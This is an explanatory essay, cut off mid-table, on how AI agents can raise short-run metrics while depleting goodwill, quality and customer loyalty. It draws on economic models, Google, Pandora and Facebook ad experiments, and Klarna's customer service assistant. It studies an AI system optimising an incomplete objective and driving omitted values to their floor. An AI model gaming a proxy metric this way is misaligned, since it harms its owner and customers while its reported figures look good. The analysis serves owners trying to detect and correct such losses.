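# Delayed and diffuse costs that owners of AI agents fail to notice

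## How an agent can improve its score while using up what its owner values

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions or makes decisions on someone's behalf. Agents now answer customers' questions, approve refunds, set prices and write software. An agent's owner, the person or organisation it works for, has to decide from time to time whether to keep it, give it more to do or retrain it. Owners mostly base these decisions on short-run metrics, which are numbers that arrive within days or weeks, such as revenue, tickets closed and user ratings. These metrics may be accurate, but the actions that raise them can also use up things the owner values that the metrics leave out, such as reputation, product quality, credibility with regulators and goodwill (customers' willingness to stay, return and recommend). An owner who notices only the improved metrics will reward the agent for actions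 that also caused these losses.

An agent can do this without deceit or even much intelligence. A rule that cut off every support call at five minutes would raise the number of calls handled but lower the number of problems solved.

An owner may miss such a loss because it comes late. A customer whom the agent treats badly in March may stay until her subscription runs out in December, long after the owner has judged the agent on its March figures. The loss may also be diffuse, meaning that it is spread over many pieces, each too small to draw attention. Even an owner who sees the whole loss may fail at attribution, the work of tracing it back to the action or system that caused it. These problems can occur separately. A lawsuit over something the agent did two years ago is a single, late loss. A few cents too much on every bill is a diffuse loss that begins immediately. If the agent starts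 work in the same week that a rival opens across the street and prices go up, the owner will notice a sharp drop in sales at once but still not know what caused it. Waiting longer before judging the agent helps with delay, adding up the small losses helps with diffuseness, and attribution requires some comparison with what would have happened without the agent.

### Goodwill as a stock

Delay is easier to understand once one thinks of goodwill as a stock, something that builds up and runs down over time, like water in a tank. The economists Marc Nerlove and Kenneth Arrow proposed this in 1962 in order to work out how much a firm should spend on advertising. As Grabowski (1977), in *The Effects of Advertising on Intraindustry Shifts in Demand*, restates their model, demand for a product depends on its price, on the stock of goodwill G and on other factors, and the stock changes according to

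dG/dt = A − λG,

where A is current advertising and λ is the rate at which goodwill decays. In discrete periods this becomes G(t) = A(t) + (1 − λ) × G(t−1). Advertising from n periods ago therefore still counts today, with a weight of (1 − λ)ⁿ. If goodwill decays at 2% a month, half the effect of this month's spending is still there after 34 months.

Grabowski fitted the model to yearly data on cigarettes, soft drinks, cereals, beer and gasoline, mostly from the 1960s, and found that advertising had a significant effect on current and later market shares in every industry except gasoline. The model assumes that goodwill decays at a constant rate, partly for convenience. Advertising is similar from one year to the next, so the data can seldom separate the effect of each past year, and the modeler has to assume some pattern. A real firm's goodwill might instead hold steady for years and then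 collapse after a scandal.

Today's sales rest largely on what the firm did in earlier years, which matters more here than the exact pattern of decay. A short-run metric usually records a flow, such as this week's revenue or savings, which can look healthy for a long time while the stock behind it shrinks. In Nerlove and Arrow's model, the firm controls A, the inflow. An agent that treats customers slightly worse than its human predecessors did changes λ instead, so goodwill drains away faster.

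### A shop that saves $30,000 a month

Suppose a shop has 100,000 customers. It gains 2,000 new ones each month and loses 2.0% of those it has, a share that businesses call churn, so arrivals and departures balance. Each customer brings in $10 of margin a month. The owner hands customer service to an agent that saves $30,000 a month in wages but irritates a few people, and churn rises to 2.2%. If N(t) is the number of customers after t months, then

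N(t+1) = (1 − 0.022) × N(t) + 2,000.

This has the same form as the goodwill equation, with new customers in place of advertising and churn in place of decay. After one month the shop has 200 fewer customers than it would have had, and earns $2,000 less. The table extends the calculation over a longer period, without discounting later money.

| Month | Customers | Margin lost in that month | Total saved minus total lost |
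|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99,800 | $2,000 | $28,000 |
| 6 | 98,860 | $11,400 | $139,500 |
| 12 | 97,870 | $21,300 | $215,900 |
| 18 | 97,000 | $30,000 | $237,100 |
| 24 | 96,240 | $37,600 | $210,000 |
| 36 | 94,990 | $50,100 | $34,200 |
| 38 | 94,810 | $51,900 | −$8,600 |
| 60 | 93,300 | $67,000 | −$677,000 |

An owner who reviews the agent after three months finds $90,000 of savings against $11,800 of lost margin, if she can see the lost margin at all. The monthly loss equals the monthly saving in month 18, and total losses exceed total savings around month 38. The customer base eventually settles near 90,900, where 2.2% of customers is again 2,000 people. From then on, the shop loses about $90,900 a month in margin to save $30,000.

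Even these figures make the agent look too good, because they count a loss only when the money fails to arrive. At the old churn rate, a customer stays for another 50 months on average and brings in another $500 in margin, so losing 200 extra customers in the first month means losing about $100,000 in future margin. Counted this way, the agent was a bad bargain from the start, giving up about $100,000 to gain $30,000, even though the payments go missing only over the following months.

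The loss continues after the owner dismisses the agent. If she sees the monthly figures cross in month 18, dismisses the agent and gets churn back to 2.0% at once, she is $237,100 ahead but missing 3,000 customers, and that gap closes by only 2% a month. Before it closes, the shop will lose about another $1.47 million, roughly six times what she had gained.

This simple example assumes that the extra leavers are typical customers. If they were the least loyal, and would have left within a few months anyway, the true cost is much smaller. The example also assumes that 2,000 new customers keep coming, which understates the cost if unhappy customers warn their friends.

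The loss is diffuse as well as late. Each month, one customer in 500 leaves who would otherwise have stayed, and each takes away $10 a month. These 200 extra departures are hard to attribute to the agent because seasons, prices and rivals also change churn, often by more than a tenth. If those stayed constant, the owner could spot the loss, since chance alone moves the monthly count of departures by only about 44 either way. To isolate the agent's effect, the owner would need to compare tens of thousands of customers served by the agent with as many served without it. The saving is easy to attribute because it appears in the wage bill in the month the agent starts.

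### Customers who leave without complaining

Owners learn about problems from complaints as well as from their accounts, and some of the irritated customers in the example will complain. Others will leave without saying anything. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (Albert Hirschman, 1970) calls leaving "exit" and complaining to the people in charge "voice". A complaint usually includes a reason, but when a customer leaves silently, the owner sees only a slightly smaller total in the accounts, with no explanation.

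Hirschman thought customers' exit could warn a firm, because falling sales alarm managers, and he expected them to respond. But he saw that sales may not visibly fall if the firm gains new customers, perhaps from its rivals, as fast as it loses old ones. In the example, 2,000 new customers arrive every month whatever the agent does, so an owner who watches new accounts sees no change. Hirschman also worried that the customers who care most about quality tend to leave first, and their complaints would have been the most useful had they stayed.

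Surveys have the same gap if they go only to current customers, because average satisfaction can rise as the most irritated people leave. The problem is worse when the agent itself handles complaints and the owner judges it by tickets closed, because a customer who gives up halfway through may well count as a closed ticket.

### Rewarding what can be measured

So far, the agent has only happened to cause a loss. Two pieces of theory give reasons to expect such losses, at least when an owner strongly rewards an agent for part of what she wants.

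Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. A factory worker paid per unit, for instance, may make more units of lower quality. Opponents of paying teachers by test results similarly feared that teachers would drop curiosity and creative thinking in favour of whatever the tests covered. Heavily rewarding the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one whenever the two compete for the worker's time and attention.

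Holmstrom and Milgrom derived how strong the pay should be. Let task 1 be measurable and task 2 not, and suppose that the worker does some of both. The best rate of pay for measured performance on task 1 is then

a₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task. The C terms describe how the worker's cost of effort rises. C₁₁ and C₂₂ concern each task by itself, while C₁₂ is positive when work on one task makes work on the other more burdensome. The denominator reduces pay to allow for the worker's dislike of risk, r, and the noise in the measurement, σ². The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured effort that a unit of measured effort displaces, so the numerator is the value of the measured work minus the value of the work it displaces. If the displaced work is worth more, the best rate is zero or negative,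 even though the employer wants task 1 done. The shop loosely fits this pattern, since $30,000 of savings displaces something like $100,000 of future margin. Its owner would do better not to reward savings at all.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why so many employees receive a fixed wage. In their example, a client can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without some effort on what can't be measured, the best contract pays no bonus for finishing on time, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. The argument also assumes that people enjoy working up to a point, so a worker on a fixed wage still does a fair amount and is willing to divide that effort among tasks as the employer asks.

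They describe goodwill as an asset that a sales force builds and that is impossible to measure, and they cite two patterns that are consistent with their theory, though neither is a test of it. Among makers of electronic components, the difficulty of measuring each salesperson's sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales force instead of using independent representatives. In fast food, franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned stores, who did much the same job, typically had no explicit incentive pay. A franchisee can safely be given strong incentives because he also owns the store's long-run value and loses by running it down. An AI agent has no such stake, so if customers leave for good, its owner bears the whole loss.

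When the result is applied to AI agents, the costs in the formula have no obvious counterpart, because an agent has no working day to divide and, so far as the owner's accounts go, no dislike of effort. Its choices still compete, since money it refunds cannot also count as savings, and time it spends on one customer's unusual problem lengthens the average time. Strong pay does have a counterpart. A developer creates it by training a system on a score, and an owner creates it by trying several versions of an agent and keeping whichever saves the most, even though nobody has told any of them to save money.

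### Leaving attributes out of the objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a conflict that comes from limited resources in the world rather than from the worker. The owner cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but beyond some point, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The owner gives the AI system an objective that covers only J of the L attributes, with J smaller than L, and the system changes the world step by step to maximize that objective.

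Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its minimum. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, and score higher, so the process would not have settled. The system only has to be indifferent to what the owner left out, not hostile to it.

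The floor may be tolerable. By the second theorem, however, the owner's losses can exceed any amount if two conditions hold: pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing attribute has a low enough floor. The first condition arises naturally from diminishing returns. The first units of extra revenue are worth some loss of quality, but later units are worth less, and each further loss of quality does the owner more harm.

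Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. They include only revenue and engagement in the objective because the other two are hard to measure. Suppose that no value can fall below zero, that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and that diversity and well-being start at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four values are 5, then falls to about 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. The sum of revenue and engagement rises throughout, from 2 to about 14.1. An owner who investigated early on would have found a real improvement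 and had good reason to let the system continue.

The theorems concern endless optimisation and don't establish when the harm occurs. Deployed agents work within limits, and many are not tuned after release. The shop's agent raised churn to 2.2% and stopped there, so the customer base settles at 90,900. An agent that kept looking for savings would fit the model better. The harm in the model also begins only once resources are fully in use. If a business is wasteful, an agent can raise its score for some time without harming anyone.

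Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two remedies. If the system can hold constant the attributes missing from the objective, a higher score is a real gain. If it can't, the owner can revise the objective at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that matter most to her at that point. This guarantees improvement if the system wastes nothing and does not change the world faster than she can react. It also requires a strong assumption, that at every interval she sees the state of the world up to that moment, including the attributes she left out. In month three, the shop's owner has a correct figure for savings, but for goodwill she has only a customer count that is 0.6% lower than it would have been, for reasons she does not know.

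An owner may also knowingly spend goodwill. In Nerlove and Arrow's model, the best level of advertising, as a share of sales, falls as the firm's discount rate rises, so a firm that badly needs money now is right to build less goodwill. Artzrouni and Cassagnard, using a discrete-period version of the model, found that the best plan over a short horizon is to adjust the stock of goodwill once, at the start, and then let it decay. An owner who intends to close the shop in a year finishes about $216,000 ahead with the agent, and customers who would have stayed longer are worth nothing to her. But an owner who plans to keep the shop for ten years is not knowingly spending goodwill if she accepts the same agent for the same $30,000 a month and believes it costs her nothing.

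## Google's search ads: measuring a cost that took months to appear

The shop that saved $30,000 a month is invented, and its loss is visible only because the example gives the churn rates. Google faced a similar problem with the ads it sells beside its search results. An automated auction, a much simpler system than an AI agent, decides which ads appear and in what order. Showing more ads brings in more money this week, but users who keep seeing poor ads gradually stop looking at ads or clicking on them, which Google's researchers call ads blindness. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) presents a way to measure ads blindness and its opposite, ads sightedness, in which good ads make users more willing to click.

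Like goodwill, users' willingness to click on ads can be depleted, and each poor ad Google shows reduces it a little. The loss appears late and is spread across many users, each of whom occasionally skips an ad she would once have opened. Users don't complain about ads they didn't notice, so complaints won't reveal the loss.

### Why more ads win an ordinary test

Internet companies usually judge a change with an A/B test, which assigns users at random to two versions of a product and compares the results. Let version A be the existing search page and version B the same page with more ads. Revenue from either page is a product of five factors:

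revenue = users × searches per user × ads per search × clicks per ad × price per click.

On the first day, version B raises the number of ads per search and slightly lowers the clicks per ad. *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog commentary on the Google paper, explains that clicks per ad fall because the company was already showing its most suitable ads and must fill the new places with less suitable ones. If ads per search rise by 10% and clicks per ad fall by 4%, revenue rises by 5.6% and version B wins the test.

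Now suppose that over the following months users learn to pay less attention to ads, and clicks per ad fall by another 8%. Revenue ends up 2.8% lower than it would have been under version A. A two-week test gives an accurate result for those two weeks, but it ends before most of the drop in clicks.

### Why a longer test does not isolate the learning

The obvious remedy is to run the test for several months and keep each user in the same version throughout. Google does this with cookies, small files that let a website recognise a returning browser. Learning then has time to develop, but the difference between the groups mixes it with something else. On any day t,

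difference(t) = P(t) + L(t),

where P is the immediate effect of that day's page, which the Google researchers call the primary effect, and L is the effect of what users have learned from earlier pages.

If P stayed constant, any change in the difference would be due to learning, but P moves with the seasons and with every other change engineers make to the ad system. If version B's advantage shrinks from 5.6% in the first week to 3% in the twelfth, users may have learned to ignore ads, or the holiday season may have ended, leaving fewer good advertisers to fill the extra places. L is usually much smaller than P, so even a modest shift in P can hide it.

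In a blog post about their paper, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang say they found it "basically impossible" to correct for these shifts with statistical models. Too many things could alter P, and they could not predict which of them would affect version B differently from version A. Any model they built would have depended too heavily on its assumptions to be a sound basis for a business decision.

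Users are also hard to track through a long test. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, a Microsoft paper, lists unstable cookies and survivorship bias among the dangers. If a user deletes her cookies, she looks like a new visitor and may be assigned to the other version, which makes the comparison less accurate. Users who give up on the product drop out of the later data, so those who remain in version B may be the ones who mind ads least.

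### Treating both groups alike

Google solved this by changing the experiment. First, it shows both groups version A to check that they behave alike. Then, for some months, it shows A to one group and B to the other. Finally, it shows both groups A again, in a stage called the post-period.

During the post-period, both groups see pages produced in the same way, on the same days, with the same advertisers. P is therefore zero, and any remaining difference, apart from chance, comes from the months when the groups saw different pages. If the users who had version B now click on 3% fewer ads than the others, they have learned to click less.

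An A/A test compares two groups that receive identical treatment. Engineers normally use it to find faults in their testing equipment, because a difference between the groups usually means that something has gone wrong. In the post-period, that difference is what the researchers want to measure.

The drawback is that an owner who wants to know in week five whether version B is doing harm has to wait until the treatment ends. Users who had version B also see normal ads again in the post-period, so they presumably begin to unlearn the habit, and a late measurement would understate it.

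### Watching the learning as it happens

To get results sooner, Google added another group that sees version B, made up of different cookies each day. The system draws them at random from a large pool each morning and returns them to version A at the end of the day. Google calls this a cookie-day experiment and compares it with the ordinary cookie experiment, in which the same cookies see version B throughout.

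On day 60, for example, both groups see version B, so the season, the advertisers and the page can't explain a difference between them. The fixed group has had version B for two months, whereas almost everyone in the changing group had version A until that morning. The difference between the groups is therefore due to what people have learned from two months of using version B. The researchers can repeat this comparison every day.

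| Comparison | What the groups see today | What they saw before | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A/B test | A and B | A and B | Primary effect plus learning |
| Post-period | A and A | A and B | Learning, after the treatment has ended |
| Cookie versus cookie-day | B and B | B and (almost always) A | Learning so far, on each day of the treatment |

This design needs many users. If the system drew 1% of the pool each day, the user behind a given cookie would see version B about once in a hundred days, too rarely to learn much from it. A company with a few thousand customers would have to draw the same people so often that they would start to learn from version B too.

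### The learning curve

Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads in this way. In each case, users' tendency to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. Exponential curves fitted the movement reasonably well, and one learning rate served for all ten. Such a curve has the form

L(t) = L∞ × (1 − e^(−βt)),

where L∞ is the eventual change in users' behaviour and β is the rate at which they approach it. Nerlove and Arrow's goodwill equation gives the same curve when a firm changes its advertising once and then holds it steady.

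Suppose clicks per ad in the example follow this curve, with half of the eventual 8% fall occurring in the first 60 days. After two weeks, only 15% of the fall has occurred, and version B still earns 4.3% more than version A. After 90 days, 65% has occurred, and the advantage has almost vanished. It becomes a loss around day 94. An owner who stopped after a careful three-month comparison would have concluded that the additional ads made no difference.

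A shared learning rate makes this easier to correct. If β is the same for every change of this kind, researchers who have measured 65% of an effect can divide by 0.65 to estimate the whole, without waiting another year. The estimate depends on the next change resembling the earlier ones. It also describes users as a group, so an 8% fall could mean that everyone clicks slightly less or that one user in twelve has stopped clicking.

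What users learned depended on the quality of the ads they had seen. Hohnhold and colleagues measured quality by how relevant an ad was to the search and how good its landing page was, and used such early measurements, called surrogates, to predict the later change. They had few data points because each one came from a separate study with about three months of treatment, and they chose simple models partly to avoid fitting noise. The models predicted users' reactions to many changes to the selection of ads, but reactions to changes in how the page looked were much harder to predict.

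Cookies that survive for months may belong to unusual people, and a flaw in the experiment might produce a difference that only looks like learning. But the difference varied with ad quality, and the researchers argue that there is no reason a flaw would produce that pattern. They also checked that larger changes in ads produced larger effects. This is good evidence that users were learning, though it doesn't show whether people who often delete their cookies learn at the same rate.

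### What Google changed

In 2011 Google changed the formula its auction uses to rank ads so that it counted an ad's expected effect on users' later behaviour as well as its expected immediate revenue. The new formula gave more weight to whether users were satisfied after clicking. Google later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. According to Hohnhold and colleagues, this was good for both users and the business, and Google made similar cuts on some other websites for which it supplies ads.

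These are Google's own accounts. All three authors worked in its search ads group, their post gives no figure for the revenue gained, and nobody outside Google can repeat the experiments. Still, Google depends on ad revenue, so it had an obvious reason not to halve its ads on weak evidence. It ran the mobile experiments in 2013, two years after it began accounting for long-term effects in the auction, so even an owner already looking for this kind of cost was showing more ads than it later judged best.

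Cutting the number of ads corrects one decision, whereas changing the ranking formula alters the automated system's objective so that it accounts for users' later behaviour each time it chooses an ad. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, Google added a missing attribute to the objective, which it could do only because it had found a way to estimate that attribute.

### When the feared cost is small

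An experiment on Facebook suggests that more ads don't always do hidden damage, as they did at Google. Since 2013, Facebook has shown almost no ads to a small random share of its users, 0.5% at the time of the study. Such a group, kept off a system for years to measure the system's total effect, is called a holdout. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) compared 53,083 users with and without ads and found no significant difference in how much they valued the service.

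The researchers used real offers of money to measure how much people valued Facebook. In the spring of 2022, they surveyed users in 13 countries, asking each whether they would give up Facebook for a month in exchange for a certain sum, which in the United States was between $5 and $100. The researchers carried out a random 2% of the choices, so a careless answer could have real consequences. In their 2024 working paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the median value at $31.95 a month for users without ads and $31.04 for users with them. The data are compatible with ads lowering the median by as much as $3.06 or raising it by as much as $1.25. The researchers also found no gap among the people who had been on Facebook longest, for whom a slowly growing annoyance should be easiest to detect.

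Users with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook in the week before the survey. The researchers suggest that ads may simply have led people off the site, and they regard time spent as a poor measure of how much people value Facebook. The lost time is a cost to Facebook's owner, Meta, but a small one compared with the revenue from showing ads. Four of the seven authors worked for Meta when the working paper came out, and a fifth had worked there during the research.

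A more important limit for detecting hidden losses is that the survey went only to people who had used Facebook within the last month, so it missed anyone whom ads had driven away for good. The result is strong evidence that ads don't gradually make remaining users like Facebook less, but weaker evidence about how many users leave.

Sahni and Zhang (2020), in *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?*, found that people used a search engine more when its ads were more prominent, although Google's results would suggest a cost. For two months, a widely used American search engine made ads less prominent for some of 3.3 million users by moving the least valuable ones from the main column to the side. The other users saw the normal page, with 20% more ads in the main column. Those users clicked on more ads and searched 2.47% more often, and Sahni and Zhang estimated that the search engine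 earned between 4.3% and 14.6% more from them.

The Microsoft paper on long experiments points out that more searching can be a bad sign, because worse results make people repeat their searches at first and later drive them away. Sahni and Zhang checked for this by measuring searches after the experiment, when both groups saw the same page, much as Google does in its post-period. The users who had seen more ads still searched more, although the extra ads were no longer there to make searching harder. People who had earlier looked up a rival search engine, and so were probably the most likely to switch, increased their searching more than average.

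The researchers conclude that the additional ads were useful. Search engines rank a website partly by how many others link to it, so a new business may appear far down the page. An ad lets it reach people sooner. The newest tenth of websites gained 10% more traffic from the more prominent ads. The rise in searching also began at least a day after the rise in ad clicks, as one would expect if users first found the ads helpful and then came back more often. An owner who looked only at the first day would have missed this later benefit.

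### Results that grew with time

Pandora, an internet radio service, ran an experiment with results much closer to Google's. Between June 2014 and April 2016, it assigned listeners to nine groups that differed in how often ads interrupted the music and how many played at each break. The schedules ranged from three to twelve ads an hour. Because some slots went unsold and the experiment covered only the mobile app, the heaviest group actually heard a little more than twice as many ads as the lightest. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses data on almost 35 million listeners.

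Listeners who got more ads spent fewer hours and fewer days on the service, and fewer of them were still listening in the final month. The effect over 21 months was three times as large as a one-month experiment would have found. Goli and colleagues offer two reasons for the delay. Listening is a habit that weakens gradually, and people need time to notice a change in the number of ads, which companies don't announce as they would a price change.

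More ads also led more people to pay for Pandora's ad-free version, so an owner who counted only free listening would have overstated the damage. An owner without an experiment would have made a worse mistake. When Goli and colleagues applied standard statistical methods to the data without using the random assignment, the results wrongly suggested that more ads led to fewer subscriptions. Listeners' habits and advertisers' demand both affect how many ads a person hears, so people who hear many ads differ from people who hear few in ways the ads didn't cause. The researchers had agreed with Pandora's management not to discuss what the company should do about the results.

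A smaller experiment tested the number of ads and their quality separately. For *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, a University of Warwick paper, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 American Facebook users who agreed to install a browser extension. The extension hid most ads for some users. For others, it kept the number of ads the same but replaced them with ads Facebook had chosen for other people. Each group had its own control group, and the changes lasted about nineteen weeks.

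Hiding 82% of the ads raised time on Facebook by only about 6% over the first six weeks. That increase was not statistically distinguishable from zero in the main analysis, although analyses that gave less weight to very heavy users did show an increase. The effect stayed small over the full nineteen weeks. In the nine-year experiment, removing nearly all ads also made only a modest difference to time spent.

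Replacing the ads with badly matched ones sharply reduced clicks on ads within the first six weeks but did not significantly change time on Facebook. Over the full nineteen weeks, though, users with badly matched ads spent 13% less time on the site than their control group. A six-week experiment, which is long by commercial standards, would have missed this. The 13% figure is less certain than the results from Google or Pandora because it comes from a few hundred people using Facebook on a computer. Up to half of the participants had also dropped out by the end, though at similar rates in every group.

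### Why the results differ

Ad quality explains much of the disagreement. The Google researchers found that what users learn depends on how good the ads are. In the Warwick experiment, a delayed loss appeared when ads got worse but not when there were only more of them. The search engine in Sahni and Zhang's study puts ads in its main column only if it rates them valuable enough, so its marginal ad was apparently still worth reading. A company that keeps adding ads will eventually run out of good ones, so it could get Sahni and Zhang's result with fewer ads and Google's with more.

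The studies also measured different things. Google measured clicks on ads, Pandora measured listening, and the Facebook survey measured what the service was worth to its users. Someone who has learned to ignore ads may enjoy a website as much as ever, because ignoring them takes no effort, while the website's owner earns less from her. Facebook's users could therefore value the service equally with and without ads even if years of ads had made them less likely to click, which the survey did not test.

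People can skip a text ad on a search page at a glance, but a radio listener has to sit through an ad or leave. Leaving may also be easier for a Pandora listener, who can hear the same songs elsewhere, than for a Facebook user whose friends are all on Facebook. None of these experiments varied how easy it was to leave, so this part of the explanation remains a guess. If it is right, owners will see the least sign of damage among customers who can't easily leave, at least until a competitor offers them an alternative.

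## Klarna's customer service assistant: what was claimed and what is known

Google and Pandora could measure a delayed loss because they had assigned users at random to different versions of their products. Outsiders know about the customer service agent at Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, mainly from the company's own figures and its chief executive's interviews. In February 2024 Klarna announced that an assistant built with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had taken over most of its customer service chats, and it reported excellent results. In May 2025 the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. A popular account combines the two events, claiming that Klarna's dashboards looked good while customers failed to get help and quietly stopped using the company.

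### The launch figures

Klarna published its first results a month after the assistant went live. According to Chain Store Age, Klarna reported that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Its satisfaction scores were on par with those of human agents. Customers resolved their issues in less than two minutes, compared with 11 minutes before, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%, which Klarna attributed to more accurate answers. The company expected a $40 million improvement from the assistant, according to Fortune (2024). Customers could still ask for a human.

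These figures are hard to interpret. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million chats would take about 420,000 hours, but 700 people working 160 hours a month supply only 112,000. Perhaps human agents handled several chats at once, or the assistant attracted shorter conversations than customers used to have with human agents. The 11 minutes may also have included time that customers spent waiting for a reply. If so, an assistant that replies immediately would cut the time sharply even if its answers were no better.

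The journalist Floyd March (2025) reports in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* that Siemiatkowski also admitted on a podcast that Klarna had not been especially good at phone menus and pages of frequently asked questions before the assistant. Many customers were asking things as simple as whether they had paid, he said, according to the trade publication CX Dive. A better help page might have answered some of those questions without any AI.

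The savings are also harder to attribute than those of the invented shop, whose wage bill fell in the month the agent started. Fintech Takes (2025), a financial technology newsletter, took Klarna's yearly spending on customer service and operations from the company's IPO filing. Spending fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023, before the assistant existed, and then to $203 million in 2024. The assistant can't explain the first fall, which was larger. It may explain the second, but whatever cut costs in 2023 may also have kept cutting them in 2024.

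### What the chief executive said in 2025

Siemiatkowski made his best-known remarks in an interview with Bloomberg, which The Star republished as *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). He said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor when organising this", and "what you end up having is lower quality". Bloomberg presented his remarks as a sign that Klarna's commitment to AI had limits.

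It is less clear what Siemiatkowski meant by "this", but he may have been criticising cheap outsourced labour. Klarna still used a few thousand agents employed by outside firms, and he had been describing a plan to replace them with people who would log in and work remotely, much as Uber drivers do. He went on to talk about investing in the quality of human support. On the podcast, he complained that outsourced agents had "limited product knowledge" and followed rigid templates.

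By September Klarna's CEO was more direct, telling Reuters that the company may have gone too far in using AI to cut costs at the expense of service and better products (*Klarna CEO admits lender went too fast on AI*, Reuters report in Business Day, 2025). This supports one part of the popular version, since he conceded that he pursued savings and lost some quality. He gave no measure of how much quality fell or how customers responded.

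Klarna's return to human agents started small, with two people in the new scheme when Siemiatkowski spoke to Bloomberg. Klarna had never fully automated its customer service, since human agents had handled a third of the chats from the start. Its spokesperson told CX Dive (2025) that same month that the assistant was still handling two-thirds of inquiries, and the company reported that service costs had fallen from $0.32 to $0.19 per transaction in two years while satisfaction held steady. The spokesperson also cited an 82% improvement in response times and a 25% drop in repeat issues. The 82% matches the fall from 11 minutes to two reported for the assistant's first month, so she may have been repeating those early results rather than giving new ones.

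Klarna kept giving the assistant more work. According to Siemiatkowski, it was doing the work of 800 people by May 2025. By November the figure was 853, and CXM (2025) reported that the assistant had saved the company about $60 million. In the quarter for which Klarna announced that saving, it spent $53 million on customer service and operations, up from $44 million a year earlier. Both figures can be right, because the business had grown and a saving of this kind is an estimate of what human agents would have cost. But an outsider can't find the $60 million in the accounts, or tell how much of the extra spending paid for better human support.

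In early 2026, Siemiatkowski said he expected Klarna's staff to shrink from about 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030, largely because of AI, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*. He has also predicted that talking to a person will become "a VIP thing", according to Semafor's *CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski's blunt truths about Klarna's AI-first future*. In November 2026, the company opened a waiting list for a second assistant, a separate product that shops and makes bookings for customers. Klarna still appears to be pursuing automation, though it now promises a human to anyone who wants one, and it has kept its customer service agent.

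### Did customers leave?

The most damaging number in the popular version of the story, a 25% rise in repeat contacts, appears to be a mistake. *Klarna Saved $60 Million with AI*, by the newsletter writer mvidmar, gives the figure without a source and concludes that one customer in four came back with the same problem. Klarna reported a 25% fall at launch, and its spokesperson repeated that figure in May 2025. Since the two numbers are the same size, someone probably reversed the direction in retelling the story. The conclusion would be wrong even if the rise were real. If 12% of customers had been coming back, a 25% rise would bring the share to 15%.

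The remaining evidence is Klarna's own claim of a fall, which no outsider has been able to check. The company had good reason to publish flattering numbers at launch and as it prepared to sell shares. Its claim is still better evidence than a contrary claim with no source.

No public figure in these accounts shows that customers left because of the assistant. Neither mvidmar nor IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire*, a July 2026 retelling, gives a number for customers lost. Klarna's active customers increased from 84 million in early 2024 to 100 million in April 2025, according to the research firm EMARKETER, and to about 118 million at the end of 2025, according to Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*.

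As Hirschman saw, new customers can hide the loss of old ones. Klarna credited part of its growth up to April 2025 to 11 million new users from Stocard, its app for storing loyalty cards, and their arrival had little to do with how well Klarna answered customers' questions. Growth then slowed. Klarna's November 2026 release, *From returns to restaurant bookings*, reports just over 122 million active users, about 4 million more than at the end of 2025. Customers leaving over bad service could explain the slowdown, but so could stricter lending or a shortage of new people to sign up.

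A rough calculation suggests that losing about 1% of its customers could cancel the $60 million that Klarna's assistant reportedly saved. Klarna's main measure of profitability, which it calls transaction margin, came to $281 million in the third quarter of 2025. Over a year, that is a little under $10 for each active customer, so $60 million is roughly what 6 million customers bring in annually. If each lost customer would otherwise have stayed for five years, losing 1.3 million of them would cancel the saving. Klarna's customer total grew by 18 million in the last eight months of 2025, so nobody outside the company could see such a loss in the totals, and nothing published shows that it happened.

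A shopper who has a bad experience with Klarna doesn't need to cancel anything and can just pay another way next time. When it launched the assistant, Klarna said it had 150 million customers, but only 84 million were active that quarter, so the larger number apparently included many people who had already stopped using Klarna.

### How good service figures can hide a failure

Suppose that Klarna's launch figures were all accurate. Each of them could still have improved while some customers got worse service.

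Satisfaction scores depend on who handles which questions. Siemiatkowski said that AI often does better than people at basic tasks, such as checking a payment, while customers with complex problems tend to be happier with a skilled human. If the assistant mostly gets the easy questions, its average score isn't comparable with that of the staff who get the rest. Even an assistant that was worse than people at easy questions could have a higher average score than staff who handled the hard ones.

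| Who answers | Satisfied, simple questions | Satisfied, hard questions | Satisfied overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans answer everything | 90% | 75% | 85% |
| Assistant answers simple questions, humans answer hard ones | 80% | 75% | 78% |

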